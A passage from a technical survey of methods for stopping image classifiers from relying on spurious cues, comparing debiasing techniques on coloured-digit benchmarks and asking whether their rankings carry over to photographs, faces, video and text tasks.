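| Split | Aligned | 96 | 94 | 92 |
| | Conflicting | 86 | 92 | 91 |

The model that was given the cue has the smallest gap between its scores on aligned and conflicting images for all three cues, so it relied on the cue least. It lost on Patch and Split because it was worse at recognizing digits. MCE's large network still used the cue to some extent, which raised its score on the aligned images in the unbiased test set. That increase accounts for about half of its lead on Patch.

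The combined model may read digits less well because of how it learns. An image's influence on training is roughly proportional to the probability the model gives to wrong labels. At the start, the cue-reading model gives wrong labels about 10% on aligned images and 99% on conflicting ones, so the 1,800 aligned images have slightly less total influence than the 200 conflicting ones. Losing so much of the training signal is harmful when there are only 2,000 images to learn from.

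Clark and colleagues suggest that MCE loses so little in-distribution accuracy because it may remove only part of the bias or may improve the large network in general. The remaining gap of about 16 points on both Background and Patch supports the first explanation.

#### Why the networks must differ in size

As a check, Clark and colleagues used the same large architecture for both networks. The results were consistently poor and often worse than with no debiasing. The network that replaced the small one often matched or beat the other on in-distribution images, which suggests that it had also learned complex patterns.

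This fits the loss function, which has no term for simplicity. The term with *w* rewards one network for learning anything that predicts the label. If that network is large enough to read digits well, it will learn their shapes, and the independence constraint will then push the other network away from shape. The method encodes the assumption that the cue is easy to learn through the difference in size between the two networks.

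The small network must also train at the same time as the large one. When Clark and colleagues trained it first and then froze it, performance was always poor and sometimes close to chance. The small network probably learned far more than the cue when trained alone, so the large one avoided valid ways of recognising the image.

### Planted cues and the easy-to-learn assumption

A flat colour is about the simplest feature an image can have, so experimenters who plant one build a dataset in which the shortcut is easy to learn. Using that dataset to test a method that assumes shortcuts are easy to learn is partly circular. The same problem applies to MCE, whose derivation assumes conditional independence. When experimenters choose the background colour using only the label, they guarantee that the colour is independent of the handwriting for any given digit, as the derivation requires.

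Clark and colleagues accept that some biases will be complex, but expect these to do less damage because models are less likely to learn them. Two results support this. When Nam and colleagues swapped the task so that the network was trained to predict the colour, the digit did no harm as a misleading feature. Split, the most complicated of the three cues, also lowered the accuracy of standard training the least.

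The reply works only if every cue is either easy enough for these methods to find or too hard to matter. Vandenhirtz and colleagues' results suggest that some cues are neither. At a bias rate of 0.95, standard training scored 85.5%, about 11 points below what Nam and colleagues got from unbiased images on a similar task. The colour was evidently still harmful, yet Learning from Failure scored 4 points lower than standard training.

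*Complexity Matters* (2024) gives a possible reason. Many of these methods implicitly assume that a network learns the cue and the signal in separate phases. Just Train Twice, for example, stops a first round of training, marks the images the network gets wrong, and gives them more weight in a second round. This requires the network to rely on the cue much more than the signal when the first round stops. It can do so if the cue is trivial to learn, but with a harder cue the two phases can overlap, and many of the marked images are then merely difficult. A cue as simple as a background colour will rarely expose this problem.

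### Detecting the cue through memorisation

Two 2026 methods look for signs of the cue in different places. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* leaves standard training unchanged and instead selects a better training set. It works in four steps:

1. Train a network briefly, and after each pass give more weight to the images with the lowest loss, so that it concentrates on the cue.
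2. Freeze it and train another network whose outputs are added to the logarithm of the frozen network's predictions, which pushes it towards the signal.
3. Average each image's loss over the training of each network. The average approximates how much a network has to memorise the image.
4. Keep the images that were hard for the cue network, and fill the remaining places with images that were easy for the signal network.

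The second step resembles Clark and colleagues' ensemble, but here the two networks only score images. The paper tests the method on 52,551 aligned and 257 conflicting images of coloured digits, and keeps a tenth of the total. If that tenth includes every conflicting image, their share rises from 0.5% to about 5%. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) for standard training on different selections of images.

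| Training images | Uses colour labels? | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | No | 56.6 |
| All, with rare groups weighted more heavily | Yes | 81.5 |
| Random tenth | No | 1.8 |
| All conflicting images plus random aligned ones, a tenth in total | Yes | 71.7 |
| Tenth chosen by the two networks | No | 83.4 |

The choice of aligned images appears to matter, not just the number of conflicting ones. The network can rely less on colour when the digits are easy to read. But the method's advantage over randomly chosen aligned images is uncertain, because results with the random images varied by almost 14 points between runs.

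When it keeps only a small share of the data, the method takes aligned photographs from across the range of difficulty. The difficulty scores for digits were too similar for this to be useful, so it takes the easiest ones instead.

### Detecting the cue from gradients

Vitry and colleagues' method doesn't require the cue to be easier to learn than the signal. It examines a finished network's mistakes on held-out images that have ordinary labels but no bias labels. If a network that relies partly on colour fails to recognise a 1, the digit may lack the colour that usually goes with 1. If it mistakes a 4 for a 1, the 4 may have that colour.

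They break down the activity of the network's last hidden layer into recurring patterns, which they call concepts. For each mistake, they use the gradient to shift the activity towards the correct answer and record which concepts switch on or off. The score of concept *k* for class *y* is

$$S_{y,k} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(E_{\text{FN}}^{y,k} + E_{\text{FP}}^{y,k}\right)$$

The first term covers images of the class that the network missed. It is the share on which the correction switches the concept on, minus the share on which it switches the concept off. The second term covers images that the network wrongly assigned to the class, and is the share switched off minus the share switched on. A colour concept should score high on both. Vitry and colleagues treat concepts with scores above 0.55 as biased.

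On coloured digits with a bias rate of 0.95, the method found concepts that matched the planted colours for most digits. It never found one for 9, whose colour was grey, perhaps because the network treated grey as the default.

Removing the concepts didn't improve the network. Vitry and colleagues tested this with three held-out sets, and compared the results with those from removing the same number of concepts at random. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. It was 31.2% before any removal.

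| Held-out set | Suspected concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Same colour bias as in training | 23.0 | 11.1 |
| No colour bias | 15.0 | 4.6 |
| Different colours assigned to the digits | 30.4 | 19.1 |

Removing the suspected concepts lowered the digit network's performance, though by less than removing random ones did. On Waterbirds, the same procedure raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%. Vitry and colleagues suggest that their digit network mixed colour and shape so closely that removing one also removed part of the other.

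The method also raised false alarms in networks trained on digits without a colour bias. It flagged between one and two concepts on average, and removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% or 75.5%, depending on the held-out set. No concept in these networks scored above 0.7, so a stricter threshold would have prevented the false alarms but might also miss real cues.

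## What happens when several cues are planted at once

Nearly all the datasets so far have one planted cue, so a network that stops relying on it can use only the digit. With two cues, a network that stops relying on one can switch to the other. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that removing a known shortcut can lead a model to exploit an unknown one. Researchers call this the Whac-a-Mole effect.

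Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, worked out when it happens in a simple linear model with two classes. Each feature adds its strength to the score of the correct class if it points to the right label, and subtracts it if it points to the wrong one. The model is right if the total is positive. Suppose that shape has a strength of 2, background colour 3 and a corner patch 1.5:

| Cues the model still uses | Only the background conflicts | Only the patch conflicts | Both conflict |
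|---|---|---|---|
| Background and patch | 0.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 |
| Background only | −1 | 5 | −1 |
| Patch only | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Removing the patch makes the model fail on images where only the background conflicts. It had classified these images correctly because shape and patch together outweighed the background. The worst score in the row still improves, from −2.5 to −1, and Alavi proved that in this model removing a cue never lowers worst-group accuracy. Removing only the background would be enough to prevent errors here, because shape outweighs the patch.

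Alavi tested the theory on photographs of cats and dogs with four planted cues: a corner patch, a tint, a border and faint stripes. Each matched the label 95% of the time. Standard training scored 99.2% in-distribution and 0.0% on the worst combination of cues. Randomising all four cues in the training images raised accuracy on the worst combination to 70.9%. But when Alavi randomised one cue while another was still in use, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points on images where the first cue matched the label and the other conflicted with it.

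Several cues can also hide one another. In a version with eight cues, changing one rarely changed the network's answer because the other seven outweighed it. Alavi found no cues in three of five runs by counting changed answers, but measuring changes in the network's confidence revealed all eight.

### Seven cues around one digit

Shrestha and colleagues built Biased MNIST to test debiasing methods when several cues are planted at once. Each image is a 3×3 grid with the digit in one cell and distracting shapes in others. The seven cues are the background colour, the digit's colour and position, the type and colour of the distracting shapes, and the type and colour of the background texture.

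Each cue has ten possible values, one for each digit. (A 3×3 grid has only nine cells, so two digits presumably share a usual position.) In training, each cue independently takes the value assigned to the image's digit with probability 0.7 and one of the other nine otherwise. For example, 70% of the 1s are green and 70% have a purple background.

A rate of 0.7 would be mild for a single cue. In Vandenhirtz and colleagues' tests with one colour, standard training still scored 94.9% at a rate of 0.8. But with seven cues at a rate of 0.7, a rule that chose the digit indicated by the most cues would be right on about 98% of the training images. All seven cues conflict with the digit in 0.9⁷, or 48%, of the unbiased test images, but in only about 13 of 60,000 training images.

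Labelling every cue creates another difficulty. Reweighting and Group DRO sort the training images into groups with the same cue values, and seven cues with ten values each give

$$10^7 = 10{,}000{,}000$$

groups. This is Shrestha and colleagues' figure, but their definition of a group also includes the digit, which makes it 10⁸. Even with the lower figure, 60,000 images would leave more than 99% of the groups empty.

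### Eight methods on three datasets

Shrestha and colleagues compared standard training with seven debiasing methods. Five use bias labels: reweighting, Group DRO, RUBi, Kim and colleagues' adversarial method and IRMv1. Learning from Failure and spectral decoupling do not. Spectral decoupling penalises large network outputs to encourage the network to learn other features besides the dominant one.

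Every method used the same network, with four convolutional layers, and the same search over learning rates and weight decay. Shrestha and colleagues then tuned each method's own settings, judging all of them by unbiased accuracy. For the methods that use cue labels, they provided labels for only one of the seven cues at a time and averaged the results over all seven choices, with three runs of each.

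They also ran each method once on two other datasets, CelebA and GQA-OOD. CelebA, which they used in their tuning experiment, contains celebrity photographs in which gender is the cue for hair colour. GQA-OOD contains questions about images. The table gives unbiased accuracy in per cent for MNIST and CelebA, and the average of the accuracies on common and rare answers for GQA-OOD.

| Method | Uses bias labels? | Biased MNIST (Shrestha) | CelebA | GQA-OOD |
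|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 42.0 | 80.3 | 44.8 |
| Reweighting | Yes | 30.1 | 87.4 | 30.0 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 27.2 | 88.5 | 26.4 |
| RUBi | Yes | 38.9 | 87.2 | 24.1 |
| Adversarial | Yes | 40.6 | 79.2 | 28.6 |
| IRMv1 | Yes | 38.7 | 79.8 | 39.3 |
| Learning from Failure | No | 56.6 | 77.8 | 45.1 |
| Spectral decoupling | No | 41.3 | 88.6 | 46.9 |

Reweighting gained 7 points on CelebA but lost 12 on the digits, and Group DRO gained 8 but lost 15. Learning from Failure came first on the digits and last on CelebA. Even on CelebA, which has only four groups, Group DRO lowered accuracy on non-blond men from 99.3% to 91.2% while raising it on blond men from 42.8% to 80.0%.

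On GQA-OOD, the results depended on how Shrestha and colleagues defined the groups. With two groups, for common and rare answers, IRMv1 and Group DRO beat standard training by about 2 points. With 133,328 groups, IRMv1 scored 33.8% and Group DRO scored 19.4%. But Group DRO did even worse with 115 groups, at 10.8%, so the number of groups can't be the only problem.

The tuning may have disadvantaged the label-based methods on the digits. Shrestha and colleagues chose the settings from a single run with the distracting shape labelled, then reused them for every other choice of labels. They set the weight of IRMv1's penalty to only 0.01, which may explain why the method behaved much like standard training.

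### Labelled and hidden cues

The results differ widely between cues, which the averages don't show. RUBi beat standard training when Shrestha and colleagues labelled the background colour (47.9%), the distractor colour (49.5%), the texture (43.1%) or the texture colour (46.8%), but it scored only 24.0% when they labelled the digit colour.

The table gives the gap between aligned and conflicting accuracy for each cue, in percentage points. Reweighting and RUBi had labels only for the background colour.

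| Cue | Standard training | Reweighting | RUBi | Learning from Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background colour | 31.2 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 15.8 |
| Digit colour | 35.9 | 37.3 | 34.2 | 28.4 |
| Position | 6.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| Distractor shape | 30.0 | 35.6 | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Distractor colour | 29.5 | 34.5 | 32.9 | 19.5 |
| Texture | 30.3 | 31.7 | 31.7 | 21.4 |
| Texture colour | 25.5 | 29.2 | 27.7 | 20.5 |

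Reweighting nearly eliminated the gap for the labelled cue, but five of the six other gaps grew by 1 to 6 points, which is a fairly mild case of the Whac-a-Mole effect. Learning from Failure reduced every gap except the one for position, but most were still around 20 points.

Shrestha and colleagues then labelled more cues at once. The table gives unbiased accuracy in per cent.

| Cues labelled | Reweighting | Group DRO | RUBi | Adversarial | IRMv1 |
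|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.5 | 25.2 | 34.5 | 44.1 | 38.3 |
| 2 | 16.1 | 17.4 | 27.9 | 10.0 | 34.3 |
| 3 | 12.6 | 18.4 | 11.0 | 10.2 | 24.9 |
| 4 | 30.1 | 19.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 25.6 |
| 5 | 38.8 | 21.9 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 28.4 |
| 6 | 43.2 | 19.7 | 9.9 | 10.4 | 24.8 |
| 7 | 44.0 | 16.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 21.8 |

Giving the methods more information usually made their results worse. RUBi and the adversarial method fell to chance. Reweighting recovered and finished 2 points above standard training, although Shrestha and colleagues write that all the label-based methods stayed below standard training.

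The group sizes may explain the recovery. Reweighting divides each image's loss by the number of images in its group. With two cues labelled, the 9% of images in which both conflict carry 81% of the total weight. With all seven labelled, about two thirds of the images conflict on at least two cues, and nearly all of these are in groups of one or a few images. Their weights are therefore similar, and the method behaves more like standard training. If so, the final score of 44.0% is weak evidence that reweighting can correct for seven cues.

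### A cue the network couldn't read

The gap for position was small even when position wasn't labelled. Shrestha and colleagues suspected that their network couldn't use position as a cue. In a convolutional layer, a 3 in the top left cell produces the same pattern of responses as a 3 in the bottom right, only shifted.

To check this, they added CoordConv layers, which give the network each pixel's coordinates as extra input. Across the methods, the position gap rose from between 2.2 and 8.7 points to between 11.1 and 25.6. Planting a cue therefore tests a debiasing method only if the network can use the cue. Without the extra layers, a small position gap is due to the architecture rather than the debiasing method.

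Labelling the position cue still lowered accuracy, even though the network hardly used it. Reweighting with position labelled scored 21.4%, about half the accuracy of standard training.

### Six cues and a different architecture

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan followed up with *OccamNets* (2022), which changes the network instead of the training method. They used a 5×5 grid and six cues: the digit's size and colour, the background texture and its colour, and the accompanying letters and their colour. They raised the bias rate to 0.95, so all six cues conflict in 53% of the unbiased test images but almost certainly in none of the 50,000 training images.

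An OccamNet can stop after fewer layers if an image is easy, and a penalty limits how many regions of the image contribute to its answer. It uses no bias labels. Averaged over five runs, it scored 65.0%, compared with 36.8% for a standard ResNet-18. Group DRO and PGI, which had labels for all six cues, scored 19.2% and 48.6%. Combining OccamNet with PGI gave 69.6%.

All six cues had the same bias rate, but the standard network relied on them to very different degrees. Its gap was 55.9 points for the digit's size and 46.4 for its colour, but only 11.0 for the letters and 5.6 for the texture colour. The OccamNet eliminated the gap for the letters but still had gaps of more than 30 points for size and digit colour. It limits the image regions it uses, which helps against letters in other cells but less against cues that are part of the digit. Without that limit, accuracy fell to 48.2%.

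### Two colours with different bias rates

Li and colleagues objected that all seven cues in Biased MNIST (Shrestha) have the same bias rate. Their own dataset, Multi-Color MNIST, has a left and a right background colour, each with its own bias rate. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) uses Multi-Color MNIST to study bias in diffusion models, which generate images.

In the main experiment, the left colour matched the digit in 99% of training images and the right colour in 95%. The table gives percentage accuracy on the four kinds of test image. "Average", which Li and colleagues call unbiased accuracy, weights the four kinds equally. The last column estimates accuracy if both colours were random, by reweighting the results so that both colours conflict with the digit in 81% of images.

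| Method | Both match | Only left matches | Only right matches | Neither matches | Average | Random colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 100.0 | 97.1 | 27.5 | 5.2 | 57.4 | 16.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 99.6 | 4.7 | 98.6 | 5.1 | 52.0 | 14.4 |
| PGI | 98.6 | 82.6 | 26.6 | 9.5 | 54.3 | 18.5 |
| EIIL | 100.0 | 97.2 | 70.8 | 10.9 | 69.7 | 24.9 |
| DebiAN | 100.0 | 95.6 | 76.5 | 16.0 | 72.0 | 29.4 |

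Learning from Failure replaced one shortcut with the other. Its biased network learned the left colour, so the method gave high weights to images whose left colour conflicted with the digit. The right colour still matched the digit in about 95% of those images, and the debiased network learned to follow it. When Li and colleagues made each colour match the digit in 95% of images, the biased network learned the left colour first in some runs and the right colour first in others.

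This helps explain why the method did so well on Shrestha and colleagues' digits. Those digits had seven equally common cues, and the method's biased network may have learned several of them together. But the two studies also used different networks and settings.

Li and colleagues' DebiAN looks for biases in the classifier's current behaviour. A second network divides the images of each digit into two groups so that the classifier's confidence differs as much as possible between them. Training then gives more weight to the group on which the classifier does worse. Training alternates between the two networks, so the second network can find a new cue after the classifier has stopped using an earlier one.

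DebiAN's average accuracy of 72.0% still overstates how well it recognises digits. A model that relied on only one of the colours would average 50%, and DebiAN correctly classified only 16.0% of images where neither colour matched.

De Moura Matos and colleagues (2026) report newer results on the same four kinds of image. Their subnetwork method, BISE, averaged 60.3%, or 70.6% after further training. VCBA had the highest average, 73.1%, and was right on 24.1% of images where neither colour matched. An earlier method that searches for subnetworks using unbiased training images had the lowest average, 36.4%, but the highest score on images where neither colour matched, 35.9%. If colours were random, it would score about 36.1%, slightly ahead of VCBA's 35.7%. De Moura Matos and colleagues acknowledge that BISE struggles when biases interact, and they have not tried it on the versions with more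 cues.

### Colour on the digit and behind it

In *BAdd*, a 2025 workshop paper, Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues coloured the digits as well as the background in Biased MNIST (Bahng) and gave both colours the same bias rate. The table gives unbiased accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Background only, 0.99 | Both colours, 0.9 | Both colours, 0.95 | Both colours, 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 90.8 | 82.5 | 57.9 | 25.5 |
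| EnD | 94.8 | 82.5 | 57.5 | 25.7 |
| BiasCon with BiasBal | 95.0 | 80.9 | 66.0 | 40.9 |
| FLAC | 97.9 | 84.4 | 63.1 | 32.4 |
| FairKL | 97.9 | 87.6 | 61.6 | 42.0 |
| BAdd | 98.1 | 95.6 | 89.0 | 69.5 |

BAdd and FairKL were 0.2 points apart with one colour at a rate of 0.99 but 27.5 points apart with two, a difference the easier test did not reveal.

During training, BAdd takes features that encode both colours and adds them to the main network's features just before the final layer. The colour features come from either bias labels or a separate classifier. Because the final layer already receives the colour information, the main network gains little by learning it too. Sarridis and colleagues then remove the added features and retrain only the final layer.

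The number of training images in which both colours conflict is a rough guide to the difficulty. At a rate of 0.95, a training set of 60,000 has about 150 such images if the two colours are independent. Standard training scored 57.9% in that case, compared with 62.5% with one colour and about 180 conflicting images. At 0.99, only about six images conflict on both colours, yet standard training scored 25.5%, higher than the 11.8% it scored with one colour and 60 conflicting images. The roughly 1,200 images in which just one colour conflicts probably also help the network learn shape.

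*Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) tests another method, GMBM, on what appears to be the same dataset and reports slightly higher scores of 96.1%, 91.5% and 74.6% at the three rates.

Sarridis and colleagues also compared methods on UrbanCars, a set of composite images in which both the background and an accompanying object usually match the type of car. When both cues conflicted with the car type, accuracy fell below the in-distribution score by 3.9 points for BAdd, 16.4 for Group DRO, 63.2 for Learning from Failure and 69.0 for DebiAN. BAdd's in-distribution accuracy was 91.0%, lower than DebiAN's 98.0%. DebiAN had beaten Learning from Failure by 20 points on Multi-Color MNIST but had the larger drop on UrbanCars, so the same methods can rank differently on two datasets even when each has two cues.

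## Whether results on planted cues carry over to real datasets

Performance on coloured digits isn't a reliable guide to performance on photographs. In their 2022 evaluation, Lee and colleagues ran nine methods, including standard training, on Colored MNIST (Lee) and three photographic datasets. They chose every method's settings by the Align-Conflict score and averaged five runs. The methods' ranking on Colored MNIST didn't match their rankings on the photographic datasets, and for one of those it was almost reversed.

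### Nine methods on digits and photographs

In BFFHQ, a set of faces, the task is to judge age and the cue is gender. The cue is the background in both Waterbirds and BAR, a set of pictures of people performing actions. The table gives unbiased accuracy in per cent with 0.5% conflicting images in training. For Waterbirds, it also gives accuracy on conflicting images alone. SoftCon is a version of Hong and Yang's BiasCon that doesn't need bias labels. BiasEnsemble builds on Learning from Failure and is meant to make its biased network more biased.

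| Method | Told about the cue | Colored MNIST (Lee) | BFFHQ | Waterbirds | Waterbirds, conflicting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Nothing | 34.6 | 73.5 | 64.2 | 37.2 |
| Adversarial (Kim and colleagues) | Bias labels | 34.5 | 76.2 | 65.2 | 38.4 |
| EnD | Bias labels | 36.7 | 75.4 | 65.5 | 40.7 |
| HEX | Kind of cue | 24.6 | 76.1 | 70.1 | 54.2 |
| ReBias | Kind of cue | 21.6 | 76.6 | 66.6 | 42.6 |
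| SoftCon | Kind of cue | 31.3 | 76.1 | 78.0 | 77.7 |
| Learning from Failure | Nothing | 62.0 | 73.1 | 59.8 | 56.0 |
| Feature swapping | Nothing | 60.0 | 71.7 | 66.6 | 56.4 |
| BiasEnsemble | Nothing | 66.7 | 69.6 | 61.7 | 66.0 |

The three debiasing methods that get no information about the cue ranked in the top three on digits and the bottom three on faces. BiasEnsemble was nearly twice as accurate as standard training on digits but less accurate than standard training on both sets of photographs.

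Spearman's rank correlation summarises how well two rankings agree. If *d* is the difference between a method's two ranks and *n* is the number of methods, then

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A value of 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. For digits and Waterbirds the squared differences add up to 212, so the correlation is 1 − 1272/720, or −0.77. The same calculation, adjusted for ties, gives these values at the other rates:

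| Conflicting images in training | Digits and Waterbirds | Digits and BFFHQ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −0.77 | −0.91 |
| 1% | −0.57 | −0.58 |
| 2% | −0.60 | −0.87 |
| 5% | −0.25 | −0.95 |
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Nine methods are too few to establish a general rule. Two unrelated rankings of nine methods would have a correlation of at least 0.70, positive or negative, about one time in 20, and these nine methods are not independent. The three that did best on digits all use a biased network to find the conflicting images, so they tend to do well or badly together. Without them, the correlations at 0.5% are −0.60 and −0.75, but these are based on only six methods.

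One method's result can also change the correlations substantially. ReBias came last on digits here, but it scored 70.5% at the same bias rate in Lee and colleagues' 2021 paper, which would have put it first. Moving it from last to first changes the correlation with Waterbirds to −0.47 and the one with BFFHQ to −0.31. ReBias may have scored poorly because of the network used. It normally restricts its partner network by giving it small filters, but the fully connected network that Lee and colleagues used for the digits has no filters. They used a ResNet-18 for the photographs, so the architecture changed along with the images.

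How well the rankings carry over also depends on the score used. BiasEnsemble had stopped following the background in Waterbirds, and it beat standard training by 29 points on the conflicting images. Its unbiased accuracy was low because it scored only about 57% on the aligned images, against 91% for standard training. When methods are ranked by their accuracy on conflicting images alone, the digit and Waterbirds rankings agree slightly, with a correlation of 0.27, but the digit and BFFHQ rankings still disagree, with a correlation of −0.80.

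The result on BAR is different again. BAR has no bias labels, so Lee and colleagues could run only seven methods on it. The correlation between results on BAR and on the digits was 0.64 with 1% conflicting images and 0.79 with 5%. But at 1%, six of the seven methods were within about 2 points of one another, and the network had been pretrained on ImageNet.

Waterbirds images are composites, and Lee and colleagues set the share of conflicting images in all four datasets, so none of these datasets is a sample of naturally occurring bias. The comparison therefore tests whether results carry over from a simple cue to a more complicated one when the experimenter still controls the correlation.

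#### A failure on faces that could be repaired

Learning from Failure needs its biased network to misclassify the conflicting images. On BFFHQ with 1% conflicting images, a biased ResNet-18 classified 74% of the conflicting validation images correctly, so its mistakes were a poor guide to which images conflicted. Lee and colleagues replaced it with a small fully connected network, which classified only 57% of them correctly. The debiased network was still a ResNet-18, but its unbiased accuracy rose from 73.4% to 80.5%, compared with 78.1% for standard training.

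The method's principle carried over from digits to faces, but its design of two networks of the same size did not. That design was good enough for digits because a flat colour is so easy to learn that a network of almost any size learns it first. Gender in a photograph of a face is harder to learn, and a large network evidently learned something about age at the same time.

Better tuning also helped on only some datasets. With 0.5% conflicting images, switching to the Align-Conflict score raised the nine methods' mean accuracy by 9 points on digits and 5.6 points on Waterbirds, but lowered it by 0.1 points on BFFHQ.

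### From digits to ImageNet and video

More of the details stay constant when a single paper tests a method on both digits and harder data. Bahng and colleagues tested the methods from their digit experiment on two other tasks. The first was sorting ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, where the cue is texture. They estimated unbiased accuracy from their texture clusters, leaving out combinations of class and cluster with ten images or fewer. The second was recognising ten actions in video, where the cue is the scene and the objects in it. The videos of the mime artists served as the unbiased test. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

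| Method | ImageNet, ordinary test | ImageNet, unbiased estimate | Video, ordinary clips | Video, mimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 90.8 | 88.8 | 54.5 | 18.9 |
| Biased partner network | 67.7 | 65.9 | 50.7 | 18.4 |
| LearnedMixin | 64.1 | 62.7 | 12.3 | 11.4 |
| RUBi | 90.5 | 88.6 | 22.4 | 13.4 |
| ReBias | 91.9 | 90.5 | 55.8 | 22.4 |

RUBi was the best method on Biased MNIST (Bahng) at the two lower bias rates, but it made almost no difference on ImageNet, and on the mimes it scored 13.4%, compared with 18.9% for standard training. It also lost 32 points on ordinary clips, so its main problem was that it hardly learned the task. Bahng and colleagues believe that recognising actions is so difficult that RUBi's rescaling of the network's outputs kept training from converging, a weakness that tests on digits are too easy to expose.

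ReBias improved on standard training in both tasks, but by much less than the 31 points it gained in its best result on digits. ImageNet left little room for improvement, because standard training scored only 2 points lower on the unbiased estimate than on the ordinary test. ReBias also raised the ordinary score by 1.1 points, so part of its 1.7-point gain on the unbiased estimate may have nothing to do with texture.

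ReBias's partner network was also less suitable for photographs. The partner used on digits could detect only colour, but the one used on ImageNet, which was limited to small patches, scored 65.9%, against about 11% for guessing. Either small patches contain much legitimate information about the object, or the texture clusters don't remove the cue. In the first case, ReBias pushes the main network away from useful features as well as harmful ones.

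LearnedMixin did badly on images with the usual cue and again on ordinary photographs and clips, so its weakness did carry over. This supports the usual defence of planted cues, that a method should at least cope with a simple cue the experimenter fully understands. If it fails, the experimenter can find out why before anyone relies on it for X-rays. But the argument depends on a fair test, and a failure with an unsuitable network is weak evidence against a method. In Lee and colleagues' evaluation, ReBias came last on digits but first on BFFHQ.

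### From digits to questions, sentences and animals

Clark and colleagues tested Mixed Capacity Ensembling (MCE) on three kinds of data besides digits:

- **Questions about images.** In training, the most common answer to questions beginning "What color is" was "white". In the test it was "black".
- **Pairs of sentences.** The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. One test leaves out pairs that a classifier can get right from the second sentence alone, for example because it contains "not". Another uses pairs that share many words, which tempts a model to say that one follows from the other.
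- **Animals.** The test images are those whose backgrounds are most misleading. A classifier that sees patches of 9 × 9 pixels was right on fewer than 5% of the patches in each.

The table gives percentage accuracy on these tests. The last column shows MCE's gain as a share of the difference in accuracy between standard training and a model that received the cue. On the digits, this share was between 80% and 144%.

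| Test | Standard training | MCE | MCE, no independence | Cue given | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about images | 57.7 | 68.4 | 59.1 | 70.3 | 85% |
| Sentences, second one uninformative | 75.6 | 77.6 | 77.2 | 79.8 | 47% |
| Sentences with shared words | 61.0 | 64.4 | 64.3 | 67.9 | 49% |
| Animals | 78.4 | 80.0 | 81.0 | 87.7 | 17% |

MCE improved on standard training in every case, as it did on the digits, but the size of the digit gain did not carry over. MCE gained nearly 11 points on questions about pictures and less than 2 points on animals. The shortcut in the questions is about as simple as a background colour, since a model can guess from the wording without looking at the picture.

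The constraint that keeps the two networks' features independent helped with all three digit cues. On the question dataset, MCE scored 66.1% with the constraint and 37.3% without it. Both scores are without a step that the table's figures include, in which the small network rules out very unlikely answers. On the animal dataset, the constraint lowered accuracy by one point. Clark and colleagues attribute this to the ResNet-18 fitting almost all of its training images. The constraint repeatedly fits a small classifier to the network's features, and this step breaks down when the features already separate the classes almost perfectly.

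The 17% for animals probably understates how well MCE did. The model that received the cue scored 87.7% on images with misleading backgrounds but 78.4% on the whole test set. A model that ignored backgrounds should not do better when they are misleading, so this one had probably overcorrected, which inflates the gap MCE had to close.

One ranking stayed the same each time the data changed. The adversarial version of MCE did worse than MCE on all three digit cues and on all the later tests.

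### Weak biases and rare cues

The experiments so far mostly use strong biases, with few conflicting images. When Lee and colleagues raised the share of conflicting images to 20%, standard training scored 92.8% on Colored MNIST (Lee), higher than all eight debiasing methods. It also had the highest accuracy on the conflicting images alone, at 92.0%. This agrees with Vandenhirtz and colleagues' results at the same bias rate.

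Results on the photographs were similar. On BFFHQ, Learning from Failure scored 83.6% and standard training 95.5%. The best debiasing methods on BFFHQ and Waterbirds beat standard training by 1 point or less. Standard training still relied on the cues, and the debiasing methods mostly failed to correct this bias. With standard training, accuracy was higher on aligned images than on conflicting ones by 7 points on digits, 5 on BFFHQ and 20 on Waterbirds.

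Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Debiasing* that biases outside benchmarks are usually weaker still, and that they also affect fewer examples. They measure the two properties separately. The magnitude of the bias for a value *a* of the cue, such as the colour red, is the distance between the overall class probabilities and the class probabilities among examples with that value:

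$$\rho_a = \text{KL}\big(P(Y),\; P(Y \mid B = a)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are the same. Prevalence is the share of examples whose cue value has a magnitude above some threshold θ:

$$\text{Prv} = \sum_{a:\,\rho_a > \theta} P(B = a)$$

For ten digits with ten colours at a bias rate of 0.99, every colour has a magnitude of about 3.8, using natural logarithms, so the prevalence is 1. Even at a bias rate of 0.3, the magnitude is about 0.12, which is above the threshold of 0.1 that Kuang and colleagues used. They found a prevalence of 1 in the existing benchmarks, but 0.08 for gender and skateboards in COCO, a large collection of photographs from the internet, and 0.15 for race and predicted risk in COMPAS, a set of records about whether convicted people are likely to reoffend.

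Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment. Suppose that half of the X-rays show a collapsed lung, that 10% show a tube, and that every patient with a tube has a collapsed lung. A tube then identifies a collapsed lung with certainty, but the absence of a tube reveals little, because 44% (40/90) of the X-rays without one also show a collapsed lung. These X-rays make up most of the set and are neither aligned nor conflicting in any useful sense. Kuang and colleagues call such images bias-neutral.

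With coloured digits, the experimenter gives every class its own colour. Kuang and colleagues proved that, with two classes and two cue values, both values can be almost perfectly predictive only if the cue is about as common as the class it goes with. An experimenter can arrange this, but nothing in a hospital makes tubes as common as collapsed lungs. A shortcut can still do harm when its cue is rare, because a classifier that relies on tubes would miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

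#### Why rare cues defeat some methods

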